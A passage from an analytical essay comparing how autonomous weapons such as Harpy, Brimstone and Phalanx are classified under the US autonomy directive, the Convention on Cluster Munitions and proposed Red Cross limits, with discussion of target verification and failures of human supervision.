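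Phalanx is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon by this test, as it is under the US directive. Scharre and Horowitz accept that the crew of such a system may be too slow to prevent a mistaken shot, but the crew can stop it from firing again. The crew is also on the same ship or base as the weapon, so they can disable it by hand if the software fails.

### How far and how long does the weapon search?

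Scharre and Horowitz concede that, technically, loitering munitions differ from guided munitions chiefly in how long they fly and how much ground they cover, and that their sensors and software may be no more sophisticated. They calculate that a Harpy with a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h can fly for at least 2.7 hours. HARM, the American anti-radar missile, has a range of 90 km and a speed of over 1,200 km/h, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. Other sources give Harpy a shorter range and a longer endurance, but by any of these figures it flies far longer than HARM.

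LOCAAS, a small American missile that never entered service, was designed to circle over a battlefield looking for targets such as tanks. It would have attacked the same kinds of targets as Brimstone but searched for them as Harpy does, and Scharre and Horowitz class it with Harpy. They therefore don't distinguish Harpy from Brimstone by the kind of target. This fits Sari's point that a homing missile moves towards Harpy's category as its search widens.

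An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a missile searches 25 square kilometres for one minute, and a loitering munition searches 2,500 square kilometres for nine hours. Multiplying area by time gives:

- **Missile:** 25 × 1/60 = 0.42 square kilometre-hours
- **Loitering munition:** 2,500 × 9 = 22,500 square kilometre-hours

The second figure is 54,000 times the first, because the area is 100 times as large and the search lasts 540 times as long. A gap of this size would explain why people put the two weapons in different classes.

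If both weapons are given the same 25 square kilometres and the same minute, each scores 0.42, so the gap between their scores closes without any change to either weapon. Harpy's crew would then be using it much as other crews use HARM, against a radar whose position they already knew fairly well.

The extent of the search therefore depends on the mission as well as the hardware, which sets an upper limit. A crew can confine Harpy to a small area but cannot keep a Brimstone in the air for nine hours. Analysts who classify weapons by their capabilities will put the two in different categories, while those who classify them by how a crew used them on a particular day may not.

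This measure is only an illustration. It counts an hour over empty desert the same as an hour over a town. It also treats area and time as interchangeable, so searching 2,500 square kilometres for one minute scores the same as searching 25 square kilometres for 100 minutes, although the crew's information is much older by the end of the longer search. It doesn't show where between 0.42 and 22,500 homing ends and hunting begins. SIPRI's dataset included loitering weapons only if they could stay airborne for more than 30 minutes, which excluded the American Switchblade because it can fly for only ten. That limit kept the survey to a certain kind of weapon, but it would be arbitrary as a test of autonomy.

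Sensor-fuzed munitions score very low. The submunitions from one SMArt 155 shell can search 0.035 square kilometres. Even if they took a minute to fall, they would score about 0.0006, roughly 1/700 of the invented missile's score. By this measure, they belong with homing munitions even more clearly than Brimstone does.

Phalanx could score very high because a crew can leave it switched on. In another hypothetical case, a gun covering ten square kilometres for 30 days would score 7,200, much closer to the loitering munition than to the missile. But its crew would be beside it throughout and could switch it off. The measure doesn't include supervision, so it makes Phalanx look more like Harpy than it is.

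### Does the weapon learn or adapt?

In an analysis for CEPA, Borsari argues instead that Harpy is automated, because it cannot learn or change the rules of its mission and attacks only within the area and range of radio frequencies that an operator selected. Its behaviour is therefore predictable, though it could still cause collateral damage. The classic versions of Brimstone, Harop, sensor-fuzed munitions, Phalanx, Aegis and Iron Dome are also automated by this test, because published accounts describe stored profiles and preset criteria but no learning in the field. Borsari found no evidence that anyone had used a self-learning, fully autonomous weapon in battle.

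Borsari's analysis is not entirely consistent. It calls the original Harpy merely automated, but it also lists loitering munitions and air defences among systems with "limited autonomous capabilities", whose operators can change the rules or abort the mission. The original Harpy reportedly accepts no orders after launch, so its crew has less control than Borsari expects of that group. An automated weapon can allow less human control than a more autonomous one because adaptability and human control are separate.

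Scharre and Horowitz say people use "autonomy" for three things that vary independently: the relationship between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of task it performs. Judged by complexity alone, one of their examples, a thermostat that learns, would be more autonomous than Harpy. Phalanx is called both automated and autonomous for the same reason. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, then says these are often "automated systems" with essentially deterministic software, such as Phalanx.

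"Predictable" is ambiguous too. Harpy's fixed rules make its response to a given radar signal predictable. But to predict which target it will attack, the crew also needs to know what is in the search area and how long that will stay the same.

Scharre accepts that complexity matters, because operators may find a complex machine harder to understand, but he sees two problems with using complexity to define autonomy. First, there is no clear place to draw the line. Once engineers build a machine for a task that seemed to need intelligence, people tend to decide that the machine is merely calculating, as they did with the chess computer Deep Blue. By that standard, no weapon might ever count as autonomous. Second, simple weapons can also be dangerous. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system, which most people would call automated, shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed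 the pilots. A major factor was that people did not fully understand how the system worked.

Roff's survey suggests that few weapons would have passed a learning test in 2016. According to Conn, Roff compiled a database of 284 systems from five large arms-exporting countries and coded each for about 20 capabilities. Most "smart" weapons scored highly for moving and for identifying targets by themselves. Few, if any, had the abilities Roff grouped as self-determination, such as setting goals and planning.

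Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a more detailed definition in 2022, which Lundgren and Wood quote as an example of what they call the demanding view. It defines an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. The agent "may also" be able to change its transition rules, which govern how it moves from one state to another. To qualify, it must also be able to identify, select or attack a target without intervention, and its users must deploy it to exert physical force against an object or person. A weapon can meet this definition even if people retain some control over it.

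How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as changing an internal state. If switching modes is enough, Harpy meets the minimum because it switches from circling to diving, and back to circling if the radar goes silent. Brimstone also meets it by going from searching to homing, and Phalanx by going from tracking to firing. Even a sensor-fuzed submunition might qualify. If the weapon must adapt in a way that its preset rules do not determine, none of these weapons qualifies. The clause about changing transition rules describes something like learning, but it is optional.

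Lundgren and Wood object that the word "agent" implies an ability to take responsibility, which would limit the definition to machines from science fiction. Their main objection is that the definition would settle the debate over a ban in advance, because a weapon that rewrote its own rules in the field could not pass the tests that the law requires. This argument is strong against any definition that requires learning, but weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard's, which only permits it. Lundgren and Wood extend the objection to weapons that change their internal states. If switching between modes counts as such a change, their argument implies that Phalanx, which navies have used for decades, could not pass the legal tests either.

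They also criticize the broad definition that the United States and the Red Cross use. Read literally, it could include attack dogs and human soldiers, and it would exclude a weapon that had temporarily broken down. Their more serious complaint is that the definition groups things that have little in common. A chatbot that picked out foreign civilians online and sent them propaganda could count as an autonomous weapon, alongside a drone armed with missiles.

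Lundgren and Wood prefer to treat autonomy as a sliding scale. Their base definition covers any machine-based weapon that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. People would then add the details they need for their purpose. Harpy, radar-guided Brimstone, sensor-fuzed munitions and Phalanx all seem to meet the base definition, so analysts would disagree about the details instead. Lundgren and Wood discuss ten kinds of detail, including the level of autonomy, the functions the machine performs, whether it targets people or equipment, and whether it can move. None of the ten specifies how far or how long a weapon searches, which is the clearest difference between Harpy and Brimstone, but Lundgren and Wood say others can add to the list.

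## Does the classification change which rules apply?

A distinction between weapons is useful for regulation if it groups weapons with the same risks together and if a weapon's category changes what a state must do. A critic can argue that the distinction between automated and autonomous weapons does neither. Governments classify similar weapons differently, and the weapons they already own often end up in the category with fewer rules. The classification would then protect existing arsenals from regulation more than it reflects differences in risk.

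*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, supports part of this argument. It observes that the debate on LAWS has often treated autonomy as a future development, although weapons such as Phalanx and Harpy have had it for decades. The British test of 2017 fits the critic's argument best, because it left every British weapon outside the category. The American directive fits it less well, because it calls Phalanx autonomous and attaches a consequence to that label.

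### The American senior review

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that its design and planned use account for risks to anything other than the target. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

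Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against very fast or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging materiel
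- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming

Phalanx on a warship is autonomous under the directive, but the second exemption exempts it from the review because it is defensive, supervised and aimed at incoming weapons. Its use against fast attack boats is less clearly exempt, because the boats are materiel but have people aboard.

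Harpy meets none of the exemptions. Its crew chooses only a category of radar, nobody supervises the original version in flight, and it seeks out targets instead of defending a position. If the United States wanted to develop and field Harpy, officials would have to review it twice. Harpy NG's operator mode would not exempt it, because the review requirement expressly covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

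For Brimstone, the answer depends on how its buyers intend to use it. The Department of Defense defines a specific target group as a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and expressly excludes a general class of target or a particular model of tank. This partly answers Gubrud's 2015 complaint that the directive did not explain how to specify a group. An American Brimstone meant only for formations that crews had already located would be exempt from the review, but one meant to search an area for any tank would need it. Commanders could not later use the exempt version for open-ended searches without approval. A version with only laser guidance would fall outside the directive, which does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand.

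Even this definition leaves difficult cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one. A salvo of radar-guided Brimstones could raise the same problem.

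Sensor-fuzed munitions are a better example for the critic. The directive excludes unguided munitions, so a literal reading could cover the CBU-105, which has a guidance kit, but not SMArt 155, which has none. Neither needs human help after release, and the guidance kit is unrelated to how the CBU-105 finds its targets. The department might, however, read the exclusion more narrowly.

The label also changes less than the list of exemptions suggests. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons both require realistic testing, operator training, legal review and appropriate human judgement. The "autonomous" label mainly adds approval by more senior officials. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through this senior review, and reports that a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems in January 2023. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon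 that needed the review, or the reviews were secret.

The review requirement could also affect weapons that never undergo review, if armed forces keep a person in the decision to attack to avoid it. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but operators reportedly have to approve each attack. The article does not establish why. If avoiding the review is part of the reason, the classification has affected how the drones are used. These rules may change, since a 2026 White House memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

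### Verifying the target

The laws of war apply to an attacker whatever the weapon's label. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone planning or deciding on an attack to take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. Sari notes that this duty is also part of customary international law. It applies both to a crew firing HARM at a known radar and to a crew launching Harpy to look for one.

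Sari argues in the Lieber Institute post that these two crews cannot complete the duty to verify at the same moment. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether such a target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. For example, a crew may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle on a sensor is a launcher or a civilian vehicle such as an ice-cream van.

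HARM's crew can do all four before firing. Harpy's crew can decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, but they have no particular radar to verify at launch, so Harpy itself has to do the rest, possibly hours later. Sari extends the point to proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can properly make that comparison for a radar whose location and surroundings are still unknown.

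The Red Cross takes the opposite view, Sari reports. It holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, when the user must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period of operation. People must make the legal judgements, though machines may perform technical tasks. Strict limits on the weapon's use would make such a judgement realistic.

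Sari objects that matching a signal to a profile does not divide neatly into technical and legal tasks, because it mixes factual and legal questions. The Red Cross also accepts that attackers should keep checking information during an attack, and when a weapon finds its own target, only the machine can do that. Sari argues that if people had to make every legal determination before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which is not the Red Cross's view.

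Sari argues convincingly that nobody has verified the individual radar when Harpy takes off. But this does not mean that the machine must make part of the legal judgement. A crew could instead satisfy itself that anything matching the profile would be a lawful target and that civilians would be safe. This might be possible over a small patch of desert for a few minutes, but it is much harder over a large area for nine hours.

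Sari suggests three ways of handling the legal assessments that remain after activation. The weapon could hand control back to a person, which would slow it down. It could make the assessments itself, though current machines cannot weigh proportionality. Or its designers could make it break off whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot handle. Harpy already breaks off when a radar stops emitting, but it does so because it has lost its target, and it does not detect civilians living nearby.

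Both sides of this argument depend on whether a person has chosen the specific target, not on whether the machine can learn. Borsari calls Harpy automated because its rules are fixed, but that classification does not relieve its crew of any duty, and they still face the whole problem of verification.

### Does supervision work?

The American exemption for air defences relies on a crew that can step in if something goes wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines how much control such crews have. It catalogues 28 air defence systems, including Phalanx, Aegis and Iron Dome, using manufacturers' material, government publications, think-tank reports and news coverage. It also studies incidents in which air defences destroyed airliners or friendly military aircraft.

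Bode and Watts conclude that automation has turned operators from active controllers into monitors, whose role is minimal but also impossibly complex. They argue that an operator with meaningful control would understand the surrounding situation and how the system picks targets, and be able to question its recommendations. In automatic mode, several close-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it, which leaves little time for any of this.

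In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, using criteria that covered many such missiles worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself but received no reply. The crew, who had trained to trust the system, had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did. The officer who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. The two incidents killed three people and were two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who later led the US Army's work on Patriot operators' vigilance, blames a complex mix of human and machine failures.

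Before the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had gone to a US Navy aircraft. The captain did not know this. The crew also told him the airliner was descending when the display showed it climbing. The ship fired four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis system, and he held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

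In both the Tornado and *Vincennes* cases, people decided to fire. A weapon whose crew approves each launch is semi-autonomous under the American directive, so these mistakes happened in the category that supposedly needs less scrutiny. This supports the critic's claim that the label is not a very good guide to risk.

However, Bode and Watts chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their evidence cannot show how often supervision fails or whether less automated systems would have done better. The *Sides* offers one useful comparison, but its captain was not fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, as the captain of the *Vincennes* was.

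*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) applies a similar method to 24 loitering munitions and their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers say most of these weapons attack only with a person's approval, which means many would not count as autonomous. But some appear able to attack without approval if their users allow it. Manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in populated areas, and 14 have target profiles that include people.

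Phalanx stays with the ship it protects and mostly fires at missiles. A loitering munition such as Harpy travels, and the people who launch it may not know when or where it will strike. Both are autonomous under the American directive, but this difference in risk is a good reason to exempt only Phalanx.

### Why leave existing weapons out?

Part of the case for leaving automatic air defences out of new rules on autonomous weapons is political. Many states own these defences, and the talks in Geneva work by consensus. A rule restricting them would probably either fail to pass or be rejected by the states that own them, much as the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

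States are not alone in wanting to leave these weapons out. According to Bode and Watts, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, judged in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, target munitions and allow a person to override them. Bode and Watts disagree with that judgment. Since the campaign has no weapons of its own, self-interest cannot be the only reason for treating these weapons leniently.

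Another part of the case concerns testing. Testers can expect a machine that follows fixed rules to respond the same way to the same input, but their results may no longer apply to a machine that changes its behaviour after testing. Patriot both supports and weakens this argument. Its problems with friend-or-foe identification had shown up in many training exercises before 2003, so people could find faults in a rule-based system. But nobody fixed them in time, and the crews did not know enough about the weaknesses to allow for them.

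These are reasons to exempt Phalanx, not to deny that it is autonomous. The American directive calls it autonomous but exempts it on stated conditions, so a version that was unsupervised or designed to target people would lose the exemption. The British account of 2018, in which Phalanx detects targets but does not select them, contains no such conditions. An explicit exemption gives the owners of air defences most of what they want and helps outsiders see what they have been allowed to keep.

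### Rules based on other features

The Convention on Cluster Munitions treats SMArt 155 and the CBU-105 differently, although most definitions of autonomy would put them in the same category. The convention does not ban a munition with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. SMArt 155 has two submunitions and meets these conditions. The CBU-105 has too many to qualify, whether one counts its 40 warheads or its ten canisters.

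The treaty aims to prevent indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. A submunition's ability to find a target by itself therefore counts in its favour, although the same ability makes it autonomous under the Red Cross definition. Inspectors can also count and weigh submunitions without asking what a crew knew before firing. But measurable criteria can favour weapons that states already own. SMArt 155 had been in German service for about eight years when states agreed on the treaty, and Germany could join without giving it up.

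The ICRC proposes limits on the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, the area and duration of its operation, and the situations of its use. In its working paper of August 2026, it asked states to ban LAWS that target people and to restrict the rest to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day is a military objective only because of its use, and it may be back in civilian service before a weapon strikes it. Earlier Geneva drafts contained this restriction on targets, but the July draft did not.

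The proposed ban on targeting people would affect none of the seven weapons in their usual roles, because their profiles describe vehicles, radars, missiles and other objects. It would matter more for the 14 loitering munitions with profiles for people. The other limits would affect some of the seven more than others. Harpy's targets, military radars, would be acceptable, but its long flights over a wide area would be a problem. The working paper gives no figures for area or duration, so states would have to decide how much of Harpy's nine-hour flight time a crew could use.

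The table shows how each set of rules would apply to the weapons if the United States were developing all of them and had joined the cluster munitions treaty. It lists the two sensor-fuzed munitions separately because the treaty treats them differently.

| Weapon | US senior review | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Limits proposed by the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone, radar mode | Exempt if meant only for targets or groups the crew has selected; otherwise required | Not covered | Target type, area and situation |
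| Brimstone, laser mode | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Harpy | Required | Not covered | Mainly area and duration |
| Harop, operator selects the target | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode | Not covered | Not covered |
| SMArt 155 | Possibly not covered, as an unguided shell | Allowed | Target type and situation |
| CBU-105 | Exempt if meant only for groups the crew has selected; otherwise required | Banned | Target type and situation |
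| Phalanx | Exempt in defence against missiles | Not covered | Probably little change at sea |
| Aegis, automatic mode | Exempt in defence of ships | Not covered | Probably little change at sea |
| Iron Dome, automatic mode | Probably exempt, though the wording mentions installations, not towns | Not covered | Possibly situation, because it operates over towns |

The Red Cross limits would still apply only to autonomous weapons, so someone would have to decide which weapons count as autonomous. Azerbaijan reportedly kept a person in the loop when it used Harop against a bus carrying Armenian volunteers in 2016. The Red Cross wants to bar autonomous weapons from attacking targets like a bus, but its limits would not have covered this attack if an operator chose the target. The general laws of war would have applied either way.
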